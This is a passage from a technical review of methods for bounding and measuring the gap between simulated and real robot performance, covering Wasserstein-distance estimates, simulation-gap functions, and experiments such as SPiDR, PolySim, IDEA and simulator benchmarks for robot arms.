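Smoothing adds the same Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them. For noise of standard deviation σ in d dimensions, the smoothed distance is at most W1 and at most 2σ√d below it, so adding 2σ√d gives an upper bound on W1. The sampling error again shrinks as n^(−1/2), but Chewi and colleagues note that its constant factor grows exponentially with the dimension. According to *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021), the intrinsic dimension affects the result through σ. Less noise keeps the smoothed distance closer to W1 but requires more data.

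Entropic methods are faster than searching for the best pairing, but they produce more spread-out couplings. The result is still a coupling, so its average distance is at least the W1 between the two samples. When the entropy term is weighted very heavily, the result approaches the independent coupling, which gave 2.0 metres instead of 1.5 for the braking car. Some software reports a figure that includes or corrects for the entropy term, and that figure can be too high or too low.

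The maximum mean discrepancy is an alternative to W1. It is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over all functions with a kernel norm of at most 1. For a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1 at every input x, Chewi and colleagues prove that the expected discrepancy between a distribution and n samples from it is at most 1/√n in any dimension, which is 0.01 for 10,000 samples. A bound based on this discrepancy needs a limit on the scorer's kernel norm, which a Lipschitz constant does not provide.

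### A lower limit from a critic, an upper limit from pairs

A critic is a network trained to give high outputs on real data and low outputs on simulated data. If its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then by duality the difference between its average outputs on the two is no larger than W1. A critic can also learn chance differences in its training set, and measuring on new data prevents these from inflating the estimate. The sampling error then shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, because the critic turns each outcome into one number.

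The critic's Lipschitz constant needs a certified upper bound. A gradient penalty does not provide one, so a critic trained with it may overestimate W1. If the certified bound is c, engineers can divide the difference between the critic's mean outputs on simulated and real data by c to get a lower bound on W1. A loose certificate weakens this lower bound, so a critic with a true constant of 3 and a certified bound of 15 gives only one fifth of the value that a tight certificate would give.

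A large lower limit on the distance can show that a simulator is too far from reality for a useful bound, but a small one doesn't show that the simulator is close, because a poorly trained critic may underestimate the distance.

Pairs of simulated and real outcomes can be used to estimate an upper bound on W1. If engineers decide which runs to pair before seeing the outcomes, the average distance within pairs estimates the expected distance under some coupling, and that expected distance is at least W1. The standard error again shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

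Even random pairing gives a valid upper limit on the distance, but the limit is usually too loose to be useful. For example, two independent random points in the ten-dimensional unit cube are about 1.27 apart on average, even though they come from the same distribution and the distance between their distributions is therefore zero. A good pairing matches runs that have the same causes.

### Replay from matched starts

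Engineers can obtain such pairs by recording the starting state and actions of a real run, setting the simulator to the same state, and replaying the actions. Suppose they do this for eight braking tests on different roads.

| Test | Simulated stop (m) | Real stop (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 1.9 |
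| 5 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 0.8 |

The average distance is 1.05 metres, with a standard error of 0.19. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, W1 is at most about 1.4 metres with 95% confidence. If the engineers assume only that no pair can differ by more than 5 metres, the 95% bound rises to 3.2 metres. With 800 tests, this bound's margin above the average would fall from 2.2 to 0.2 metres.

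The stopping distance can serve as a critic with constant 1. Its average is 0.98 metres higher in the real tests, so the lower and upper estimates nearly agree. If W1 were 1.4, the average score from a braking scorer with a constant of 0.2 per metre would change by at most 0.28. The engineers could get a more precise answer for that one scorer by rating the 16 stops directly, but W1 also covers scorers they have not built yet.

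Randomness makes the upper limit looser. If real and simulated stops vary independently around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, replay gives an average distance of 0.56 metres even for a perfect simulator. Repeating each test and matching its real outcomes to its simulated ones reduces this excess, but again requires estimating a distance between samples.

Engineers can estimate the average one-step error over the states and actions that the policy visits by replaying single steps of a real run in the simulator. To apply this estimate to a different policy, they need a coverage factor such as the κ in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Putting an upper limit on Δ, the largest one-step error anywhere, requires an assumption about the states between those tested.

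Some robots are also hard to start from the same state in simulation and reality. Dao and Fern note that legged robots are so sensitive to their starting state that the simulated and real runs soon diverge. Resetting the simulator more often would help, but requires accurate measurements of the body's position and velocity, usually from a motion-capture system. Dao and Fern therefore compare the distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and actions, ignoring their order in time. Less than five minutes of real data was enough to adjust a simulator so that retraining in it substantially reduced the robot's drift. At 50 actions per second, five minutes gives 15,000 samples, but neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so confidence formulas for independent data would greatly overstate the precision.

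### Simulation-gap functions

In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) bound the one-step error, including at states between those tested, with a function of state and action that they call a simulation-gap function. The gap is between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality.

The method first chooses states so that every possible state lies within ε of one of them. It then runs both the model and the simulator for one step from each chosen state with every available action. Let e(x, u) be the absolute difference, in one coordinate, between the next states they produce after action u in state x.

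An optimizer then looks for a formula g(x, u) that is at least as large as e at every sample. The user chooses the terms of g, such as squares and products of the coordinates, and the optimizer adjusts their weights to minimize the largest sampled value of g. This is a scenario program, an optimization problem that imposes conditions only at sampled points instead of at infinitely many points.

The last step extends the limit to all other states. If e has Lipschitz constant L_1 and g has L_2, then

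e(x, u) ≤ g(x, u) + (L_1 + L_2)·ε.

The proof moves from x to the nearest sample and back, as in the covering argument for learned rewards.

For a pendulum simulated in the physics engine PyBullet, smaller distances between samples gave tighter limits.

| ε | Largest limit for angle | Largest limit for angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0110 | 0.0172 | 0.2028 |
| 0.0056 | 0.0076 | 0.0659 |
| 0.0022 | 0.0048 | 0.0555 |

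In the middle row, the fitted formula accounts for at most 0.0245 of the velocity limit, and the Lipschitz term adds 0.0414. The paper assigns the fitted functions to ε = 0.0022, but their constants match 0.0056. The model can turn through an angle of at most 0.0025 in one step, and even the best angle limit is almost twice that. Since both systems are deterministic here, W1 between their next states is the distance between two points, and the last row limits Δ between model and simulator to about 0.056.

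Sangeerth and colleagues then computed controllers that tolerate any error within these limits. A controller designed without the limits let the simulated pendulum leave its permitted range. One designed with them kept it inside, but from a smaller set of starting states. In a second case study, a wheeled TurtleBot simulated in Gazebo hit an obstacle when its controller was designed without the limits, and reached its target when they were included.

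The paper claims "100% correctness guarantees", but it estimates the Lipschitz constants from finite data. Such an estimate can miss a steep region, as sampled gradients of a network can, and the bound can then fail between samples.

### The stochastic version and its confidence

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend the method to simulators with random noise in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They run the simulator 1,000 times from each sampled state and action, and compare the average next state with the model's prediction. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the variance of a single outcome is at most M, the average of N runs differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most M/(δ²N). They add margins for this error to the fitted formula and the Lipschitz term.

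Adding up the failure probabilities for all coordinates gives a stated confidence of 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum. In 1,000 simulated runs from one starting state, the TurtleBot had no collisions, compared with 44 when it used the controller from the deterministic method.

The stated confidence is less reliable than these results suggest. Putting the variance limits printed for the TurtleBot into the paper's formula gives a confidence of about 57%, so at least some of the printed numbers must be wrong. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time, whereas the fitted formula depends on all the samples. If 1,000 averages each had an independent 0.28% chance of being off by more than the margin, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was.

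The TurtleBot's position error limit is about 0.11 in each direction, but the model's robot moves at most 0.01 per step. No controller could compensate for errors that large at every step, so the collision-free runs suggest that the actual errors are much smaller than the limit.

The bound for the stochastic case also covers only the mean next state, and two distributions with the same mean can be far apart. Because the model is deterministic, also bounding the noise variance is enough to bound W1, the Wasserstein distance between the model's prediction and the distribution of real next states. W1 is at most the distance between the prediction and the real mean, plus the square root of the summed variances of the real next state's coordinates.

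Halving ε multiplies the number of states by about 4 for the pendulum, which has two state coordinates, and by 8 for the TurtleBot, which has three. For an arm with seven joints, each with a position and a velocity, the factor is about 16,000. Covering the TurtleBot's stated range with ε = 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million states, and with 441 actions and 1,000 repetitions this means over two trillion simulated steps. Finishing in the reported 8.7 hours of data collection would require almost 70 million steps per second. The robot's motion on a flat floor does not depend on its position, so sampling only its heading would avoid most of this work, but the paper does not describe doing this.

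Running the method on a real robot instead of the simulator would test the model against reality, but Sangeerth and colleagues leave this to future work. For the pendulum with ε = 0.0022 and 25 actions, it would take at least 660,000 real trials, or about eleven weeks at ten seconds each. Without such trials, the distance from the simulator to reality is unknown, and engineers must still add it to the distance from the model to the simulator.

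### Outcome distances for a robot and live fish

Comparing the outcomes of whole runs takes far fewer trials. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) tested four models of fish behaviour this way in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*. For each model, they trained a policy in simulation to steer a robotic fish and lead another fish back and forth between two goals. They then ran each policy with a live guppy. The outcome was the number of goals the fish reached in 15 minutes, and each policy had 18 simulated and 18 real trials.

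| Fish model used in training | Mean goals, simulated | Mean goals, real | W1 in goals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 (44.5–56.6) |
| Rules for three distance zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 (31.3–37.9) |
| Social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 (21.2–38.6) |
| Neural network trained on guppies | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 (5.3–11.0) |

For the zone and force models, W1 equals the difference between the means. For the neural network, the means differ by only 1.1 goals, but W1 is 7.8 because the live fish varied much more than the simulated ones. A score that depends on this variation, such as the share of trials with very few goals, could therefore be wrong even though the average is nearly right.

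Hocke and colleagues found that all four differences were larger than chance would explain. When they compared simulated trials that used the same fish model, W1 was at most 1.22. It would probably be higher for live fish, because live fish vary more and there were only 18 trials per policy. The intervals come from resampling the observed trials, so they don't remove the upward bias of the sample estimate or account for rare behaviour that no trial showed. If a trial could have up to 70 goals, the upper limit that holds for any distribution would be 29 goals above each estimate.

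A policy could also succeed even if its simulator matched reality poorly. The policy trained with the force model led live fish to the most goals, even though the model greatly overestimated how well the policy would work.

Hocke and colleagues also compared nine quantities measured 25 times a second, such as the distance between fish and robot. Successive measurements are not independent, so they treated each trial as one unit and took the median distance over all pairs of one simulated and one real trial. The neural network had the best average rank. The simple following model matched the changes in distance between fish and robot well because its policy moved to the goal and waited there, which shows that a close match in one quantity can be a coincidence.

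### Distances between outcomes and between dynamics

An outcome distance reflects everything that happens during a run, including errors that accumulate, feedback that corrects them, and the states the policy reaches. Using it requires neither a closed-loop constant K nor a Lipschitz constant for a value function. For a single number such as goals reached, the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2), regardless of the state's dimension. If a score changes by at most 0.01 per goal, a W1 of 7.8 limits the change in the average score to 0.078.

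The distance between simulated and real dynamics can be large because of details that do not affect the outcome. None of the four fish models reproduced the long motionless periods of live guppies, but the neural network predicted the average number of goals well. Large one-step errors can also cancel out over a run, and only a comparison of outcomes reveals this.

However, an outcome distance applies only to the policy and conditions of the trials. When Hocke and colleagues paired a policy with a simulated fish model other than the one it was trained on, the distribution of goals shifted by a W1 distance of 7.9 to 47.5. Engineers would therefore need new real trials after each round of training. One-step distances can apply to untried policies, under the coverage and Lipschitz conditions given earlier.

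## Experiments with policies trained under these bounds

Several groups have trained policies with methods based on the multi-step bounds and run them in a different simulator or on a real robot. The results show how well the methods work, but they are evidence for the bounds themselves only if the experimenters also measured the quantities in them.

### Limiting a learned model

In 2018, Asadi and colleagues compared the Wasserstein distance (W1) with other measures on random ten-state environments and found W1 informative only when nearby states had similar rewards. They also trained policies inside learned models of two standard control tasks, with the learned model standing in for the simulator and the original task, itself simulated, for reality.

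Asadi and colleagues tested policies on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and Pendulum. They trained networks to predict the next state, using 15,000 recorded transitions for Cart Pole and 10,000 for Pendulum, and limited the networks' weights to a chosen value k. For each k, they trained 20 networks and kept the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy using this network as the model, with the true reward, and tested the policy in the original task. In both tasks, an intermediate k gave the best policy.

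A very low limit prevents the model from reproducing the dynamics. Suppose the real car's offset from the lane centre grows by 4% per step, but the model's Lipschitz constant can be at most 1. The model must then be wrong by at least 4 cm at some offset within one metre of the centre, whereas the one-step simulator error Δ in the lane-keeping example was only 1 cm.

The theorem does not directly explain the poor results at high k, because its bound already uses the smaller of the model's and the real system's closed-loop constants. If the model's constant is the larger one, lowering it tightens the bound only if Δ also falls. Δ may well fall, because limiting the weights makes it harder for a network to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Asadi and colleagues cite earlier findings that such limits improve predictions on new data.

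They label k as the Lipschitz constant in their results but describe it as a limit on the weights. The network's constant also depends on the number and width of its layers, so the best k for one network is only weak evidence of the best constant for another.

The model for random environments consisted of several networks trained together, each representing one possible deterministic move, along with the probability of each move. In a test with 30 points drawn from five functions, the final W1 error was again lowest for an intermediate Lipschitz bound. In a grid world, an agent had to avoid two ghosts that moved at random. A model that predicts the average next position fails here because the ghosts' average movement is zero. If a ghost steps one cell left or right with equal probability, a prediction that it stays still has the correct mean but a W1 error of one cell. Planning with the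 group of networks gave better results than planning with this model or with a table of observed transitions.

### The ideal penalty in SPiDR

As and colleagues based SPiDR on the bound that combines the real value function with visits in the simulator. A policy must maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost, for example from collisions, within a budget. The average cost over randomized simulators can be within the budget when the real cost is not, so SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost c of each state and action:

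c(s, a) + γ·L_C/(1 − γ) · max W1(s, a).

L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the real value function for costs, and the maximum is the distance from reality to the farthest simulator. If the average total of these penalized costs is within the budget in simulation, the actual cost is within the budget in reality. The proof relies on the penalties adding up to at least the largest difference the transfer bound allows.

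The penalties are larger than the proof requires. The transfer bound averages the one-step distances with weights that sum to 1, but the total cost adds the penalties with weights that sum to 1/(1 − γ). A penalty of γ·L_C·max W1 would therefore be enough. For γ = 0.95, the published penalty is 20 times as large. The theorem still holds, but the extra factor can rule out safe policies.

As and colleagues give an example with two actions and a cost budget of 10.45. The safer action has a cost of 9.5 in simulation and 10.45 in reality, so it just meets the budget. The smaller penalty adds 0.95 to each action's simulated cost, which permits the safer action and excludes the other. The published penalty adds 19, which excludes both actions and leaves no permitted policy.

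The theorem also assumes that L_C is finite, which the costs in the robot experiments make doubtful. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, a step has a cost of 1 if any joint angle exceeds 75% of its limit, and 0 otherwise. The value function includes the cost of the present step, so it jumps at the same angle unless a jump in the expected later costs exactly cancels this one. The race car's cost jumps at the edge of an obstacle. Random motion could smooth the average over next states enough for the argument to hold, but this would need a different proof.

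### The penalty used in practice

Because L_C and W1 are unknown without real data, SPiDR replaces the ideal penalty with λ·v(s, a), where λ is set by hand. To compute v, it starts n simulators with different parameters in the same state, applies the same action in each, and adds up the variances of the next state's coordinates across the simulators.

The variance v measures how much the simulated outcomes differ from each other, which may have little to do with how far they are from the real outcome. Suppose two simulated cars stop after 10 and 12 metres, and the real car stops after 14. Then v is 1 square metre, and the larger of the two distances from the real outcome is 4 metres. If the simulated cars stop after 13.9 and 14.1 metres and the real car stops after 20, v is a hundred times smaller, but the larger distance is 6.1 metres.

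As and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence of reality from the average simulator. In the example, this divergence is infinite because no simulated car stops where the real one does.

The variance also includes randomness within each simulator. In the example with two actions, all the simulators are identical, but v is still about 0.25 because the next state is random. A penalty based on v can therefore discourage a policy from entering unpredictable states that the simulators model perfectly.

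As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

max W1(s, a) ≤ C₁·v(s, a) + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where ε is the limit on the divergence and C₁ to C₄ are constants. Another assumption keeps v above a fixed minimum, so a large enough λ makes the penalty cover all four terms. The size needed depends on ε and L_C, which are unknown.

The terms that depend on n are also too large to be useful. In the proof, they grow with the number of possible states. For ten states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, one of these terms alone is 4.2 times the diameter of the state space, although W1 can never exceed the diameter. For continuous states, such as joint angles, that term is infinite.

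The units used to describe the robot also matter. Changing one coordinate from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 but its distances by only 100, so a value of λ that works with one choice of units may be wrong with another.

### Six simulated tasks

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR by training in one set of simulators and measuring costs in another. The six tasks were a swinging cart pole, a walking humanoid, a two-legged walker, a running four-legged robot, navigation among hazards, and a race car. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

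In five tasks, the test environments varied at least one parameter that had been fixed in training. For the two-legged walker, training varied only the motor strength, but the test also varied the length of the torso. For the race car, the training model left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test model included them along with detailed motor dynamics. This is closer to a real transfer problem because no setting of the training parameters reproduces the test model.

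SPiDR kept the cost within the budget in all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single simulator exceeded it in every one. RAMU, an earlier method that trains policies using pessimistic estimates of future costs and rewards, performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks taken from an established benchmark, but exceeded the budget with the race car. When As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings in domain randomization from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the race car still exceeded its budget, as one would expect if the error came from missing tyre forces.

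SPiDR added little computing time. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to keep the cost within the budget. SPiDR also worked for a cart pole controlled from 64-by-64-pixel images. It still computed its penalty from the true simulated states, so this experiment did not require a distance between images.

As and colleagues also compared the average penalty, λ·v, with the difference in cost between training and test environments. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only slightly for the humanoid. They conclude that the penalty covers the discrepancy between the models. But they compared it with the cost gap, not with W1, and for any v above zero, a large enough λ makes the penalty larger than the gap.

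### A race car and a four-legged robot

In the real trials, As and colleagues ran each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on the Unitree Go1, where every policy received the same sequences of movement commands. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both robots. Domain randomization exceeded it on both, although it had stayed within the budget in simulation.

Safety did not noticeably reduce performance. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because its slower driving avoided overshooting the target. A second training algorithm gave the same result for costs on the Go1.

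SPiDR completed all ten of its Go1 trials without a fall, while RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. The comparison favours SPiDR, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better when combined with domain randomization. Ten runs without a fall are limited evidence of safety. If the runs are independent, a policy that falls a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of completing all ten.

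In a further test on the race car, As and colleagues tried a simpler safety margin. They lowered the cost budget during training, in one case to zero, without adding a penalty. Costs on the real car fell but stayed above the original budget. This suggests that it matters in which states a policy is cautious, because a lower budget does not distinguish between states that the simulators model well and badly. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero budget even in simulation.

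As and colleagues chose λ partly by testing on the real robots. They first estimated the typical size of v in simulation and picked a range of λ that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. On the real system, they started with the largest value and lowered it until the cost was close to the budget. For the race car they tried 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and at 45 the car stayed within its budget and still reached its target.

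The first trial with a large λ can fairly be called a transfer without real training data. The final λ, however, was tuned on real data, so the close match between the real cost and the budget is a result of that tuning rather than a successful prediction. The theorem applies only if λ·v is at least as large as the ideal penalty, which the trials did not test.

### Training in several simulators

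*PolySim* trains one policy in several physics engines at once, assuming that some mixture of them is closer to reality than the best single engine. The paper depicts reality as a point among the simulators, with the mixture near the middle, but this depiction can be misleading.

If the real next state is certain, its W1 distance to a mixture is the weighted average of its distances to the simulators, so at any one state the mixture cannot be closer than the best simulator for that state. The mixture can still have a smaller Δ, because Δ is the maximum over all states. Suppose one simulator is wrong by 2 cm on ice, another is wrong by 2 cm on gravel, and each is exact everywhere else. Each has a Δ of 2 cm, but an equal mixture is wrong by 1 cm on both surfaces, so its Δ is 1 cm. If both simulators were wrong by 2 cm on ice, the mixture's Δ would still be 2 cm.

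The mixture in the proof also differs from the one used in training. The proof assumes a new random choice of simulator at every step, whereas in training each copy of the environment stays in one simulator. If one simulator pushes a car 1 cm to the left per step and the other pushes it 1 cm to the right, the car is 100 cm from the centre after 100 steps in either simulator. With a new random choice at each step, it is typically about 10 cm away.

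The main experiment used 14 recorded human motions for a simulated humanoid. A run failed if the average position error of the body exceeded half a metre at any point. The table gives success rates in four physics engines. None of these policies was trained in MuJoCo.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
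| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

Training in all three engines raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56.4%. The paper's headline improvement of 52.8 percentage points is relative to training in IsaacSim alone, the worst single engine for this test. The improvement over IsaacGym, the best single engine, is 6.4 points. More engines did not always help, since adding IsaacSim to Genesis lowered success in MuJoCo from 12.1% to 10.0%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible weights and the difference between two scores, not the success rate in a new engine.

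Success rates differed by the direction of transfer, although the W1 distance between two engines is the same in both directions. Policies trained in Genesis succeeded in IsaacGym 4.3% of the time, while policies trained in IsaacGym succeeded in Genesis 22.9% of the time. The bounds allow for this difference because each policy visits different states and has a different value function.

For a single motion, the paper also compared training in all three engines with ordinary domain randomization in one engine. The success rate in MuJoCo was 100% with all three engines and 10% with domain randomization. Training in the engines one after another worked much worse than training in all of them together, probably because the policy forgot what it had learned in the earlier ones.

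Policies trained with domain randomization in several engines ran successfully on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The paper reports no success rates or tracking errors for these trials, so they show that transfer is possible but not whether the additional engines improved it.

### Matching the effect of each action

*IDEA* tries to reduce the one-step error itself. Its policies choose among simple movements, such as "20 cm ahead" or "turn left by 0.15 radians". On the real vehicle, a feedback controller adjusts the motor commands until the movement is complete. The policy then doesn't need an accurate model of friction or motor strength, as long as each movement has the same effect in simulation and in reality.

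The experiments used two wheeled vehicles in four navigation tasks, with ten real-world runs of each method on each task. The methods compared included domain randomization and two that adapt to recent movements, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) and the Hybrid Internal Model (HIM). The success counts below are calculated from the paper's collision and timeout rates.

| Method | Actual forward movement (20 cm in simulation) | Actual left turn (0.150 rad in simulation) | Successful runs out of 40 |
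|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 13.4 cm | 0.135 rad | 14 |
| RMA | 14.0 cm | 0.127 rad | 21 |
| HIM | 14.5 cm | 0.113 rad | 20 |
| *IDEA* | 19.4 cm | 0.147 rad | 36 |

The method with the smallest errors succeeded most often. None of its runs ended in a collision, although four ran out of time. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to confirm smaller differences within one task. In the maze, for example, the method succeeded in eight runs and HIM in six.

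The other three methods do not follow a clear pattern. Of these, domain randomization had the largest error in forward movement but the smallest in turning, and it succeeded least often. Unlike the others, the new method also made the vehicles wait for each other before each movement. The paper does not test this change separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better coordination rather than smaller one-step errors.

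The paper's value bound is γ·L_V·ε/(1 − γ), where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the simulated value function and ε limits the one-step error. For example, these measurements show that when both vehicles move forward, each falls short by about 6 mm, so their combined error is about 12 mm. With ε = 12 mm and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound would be about 1.2 metres times L_V.

The paper assumes that L_V is finite but does not estimate it. Suppose the value falls by 5 points (the paper's penalty for a failed run) over 10 cm near a wall. L_V is then at least 50 per metre, and the bound is at least 59 points, far more than the penalty. The measured errors are small, but a useful bound would also need a much smaller L_V or a lower discount factor.

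The 12 mm is also an average, whereas ε must cover every state and action. A vehicle may move less accurately on a slope or close to a wall. The policy can correct some of these errors because it observes the vehicle's position before each movement. Without corrections, 100 forward movements would leave a vehicle 0.6 metres short of its simulated position, or 6.6 metres short with domain randomization.

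### A full-size van

Robots and vehicles can also fail because their sensors give the policy inputs it never received in simulation. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a driving policy trained in the CARLA simulator. A vision-language model helped calculate the reward during training, but the finished policy drives without it.

In the simulator, the policy receives a perfect view of the road from above, as a grid of 192 by 192 cells with 14 values per cell. A real van has only a forward-facing camera, so Huang and colleagues approximate this view by labeling the objects in the camera image and projecting them onto the road surface. A second component converts the policy's outputs into physical commands suited to the van. Training introduces the new actions and the new observations in separate phases.

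Huang and colleagues ran the policy, trained without real driving data, on a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. Calibrating the system for the van took about 30 minutes. The van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and responded to a stop sign. They call this a proof of concept, and also give a guarantee that bounds the performance gap by three error terms.

The multi-step bounds can also include sensor errors. Suppose an observation is wrong by at most e, the policy's action changes by at most L_π per unit of observation, and the next state changes by at most L_a per unit of action. The sensor error then adds at most L_a·L_π·e to the one-step error. If the lane-keeping car steers back by a tenth of its measured offset, a measurement error of 20 cm moves it by 2 cm. Adding the simulator's error of 1 cm brings Δ to 3 cm, and for K = 0.9 the bound on lost reward rises from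 1.3 to 3.9 points.

This calculation also gives a reason to limit the policy's own Lipschitz constant. A policy that reacts half as strongly to its observations makes half the movement error from the same sensor error. But it also corrects real offsets more weakly, which can raise K. If the policy corrects a twentieth of the offset instead of a tenth, K rises from 0.9 to 0.95, while the sensor error moves the car by only 1 cm, so Δ falls from 3 cm to 2 cm. In this example the two changes offset each other, and the bound stays at about 3.9 points.

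### What the experimenters measured

The table covers the experiments whose methods rest directly on W1.

| Experiment | Lipschitz constant | W1 distance | Numerical bound compared with the observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues, random environments | Not limited | Computed | No, only the correlation between W1 and the error in value |
| Asadi and colleagues, Cart Pole and Pendulum | Limited indirectly, through the model's weights | Not reported | No |
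| As and colleagues, six simulated tasks | Assumed finite, included in λ | Replaced by the variance among simulators | No, only the penalty with the cost gap |
| As and colleagues, two robots | Assumed finite, included in λ | Replaced by the variance, with λ adjusted on the robots | No |
| *PolySim* | Assumed finite | Assumed smaller for the mixture | No |
| *IDEA* | Assumed finite | Average effect of each action measured | No |

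None of these experiments combined a certified Lipschitz constant with an upper limit on W1. The experiments on random environments came closest, since both W1 and the true values were available, but those environments had only ten states.

### Why successful transfer does not confirm a bound

A bound limits the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in reality, so success in real runs is not enough to measure that gap. A policy that succeeds in 90% of real runs has no gap if it also succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, but it has a gap of 10 percentage points if it always succeeds in simulation. A policy that fails every run in both settings also has no gap.

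A small measured gap between simulation and reality is weak evidence for a Lipschitz bound if the bound is large. A vacuous bound holds whatever the robot does, so no trial can test it. If nobody has calculated the bound, the measured gap can't be compared with it.

An observed loss below the calculated bound can also hide a wrong assumption. Suppose engineers believe that the lane-keeping car has a K of 0.9, which gives a bound of 1.3 points, and they observe a loss of 0.5. If K is really 1, the correct bound is 3.8. The trial doesn't reveal the mistake, but a simulator error that always pushes the car in the same direction could later make it lose more than 1.3 points.

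Training methods also change several things at once. SPiDR made the race car drive more slowly, and slower driving may reduce collisions whether or not the penalty reflects W1. Engineers could test whether the penalty helps beyond slowing the car by comparing SPiDR's policy with one that drives equally slowly but was trained without a penalty for disagreement among simulators.

A gap above the calculated bound is more informative because, barring sampling error, it proves that at least one assumption or measurement is wrong. Engineers can look for such cases cheaply by using a second simulator in place of reality. If both simulators are deterministic, running both for one step from the same state with the same action gives the W1 distance at that point directly. As and colleagues' two race-car models would suit this test. Engineers could strengthen the tyre forces in small steps, calculate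 the bound each time before running the policy, and check whether the gap in cost ever exceeds it.

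## Trials that compare simulated and real scores of the same policy

Engineers can measure the sim-to-real gap directly by running the same policy in simulation and in reality and comparing its average scores. This requires no Lipschitz constant or W1 distance, but the result applies only to the policies and conditions they tested.

### Three simulators for testing robot arms

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2025) introduced SIMPLER, a collection of simulated versions of common robot-arm setups. Li, Hsu and colleagues reduced the differences in motor control and appearance between the simulated and real setups without making exact replicas. In over 1,500 pairs of simulated and real runs, covering two robots and eight families of tasks, the policies' simulated scores correlated strongly with their real scores. SIMPLER also reproduced how sensitive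 individual policies were to changed conditions.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *PolaRiS* that SIMPLER's scores do not correlate strongly with real ones for recent generalist policies, which follow written instructions across many tasks. SIMPLER copies the background from a real photograph, which works only if the camera stays still, but most generalist policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

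PolaRiS instead reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from a two-to-five-minute video. It represents the scene as many small coloured discs, which can be rendered realistically from any angle, and extracts surfaces for the physics engine from them. A generative model creates the movable objects from photographs. Because some differences from real images remain, Jain and colleagues briefly fine-tune each policy on simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks. The simulated scores then correlated with real scores at 0.9 on average, and with scores from RoboArena, a large real-world benchmark, at 0.98. Openly available video models, which predict camera images instead of simulating physics, did worse because they often got physical interactions wrong.

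Lipschitz bounds apply to one fixed policy, so the fine-tuning affects any comparison with them. If engineers test the fine-tuned policy in simulation but deploy the original, the gap between simulated and real scores also includes the effect of fine-tuning.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, automate more of the process. Their system turns one video into separate objects, including ones with moving parts such as drawers, and uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction. On seven tasks, including some with several steps and some that needed two arms, simulated and real success rates for five types of policy had a mean correlation of 0.911. Ranawaka and colleagues report a correlation more than 0.59 higher than PolaRiS's, but they ran this comparison without the fine-tuning that PolaRiS relies on. With fine-tuning, PolaRiS's own average correlation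 was about as high as SimFoundry's, although on different tasks.

A correlation from only five policies is uncertain. On a single task, a correlation of 0.911 has a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.99 under the usual normal approximation. Averaging over seven tasks narrows the interval, but the tasks may not be independent, since the same types of policy may have similar strengths in all of them.

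### Correlation and calibration

Let R_i be the real score of policy i and S_i its simulated score, with averages R̄ and S̄ over all policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(S_i − S̄)²).

The formula subtracts each average first, so a constant error in the simulator has no effect on r. Three invented policies show how large this error can be:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Gap |
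|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| C | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

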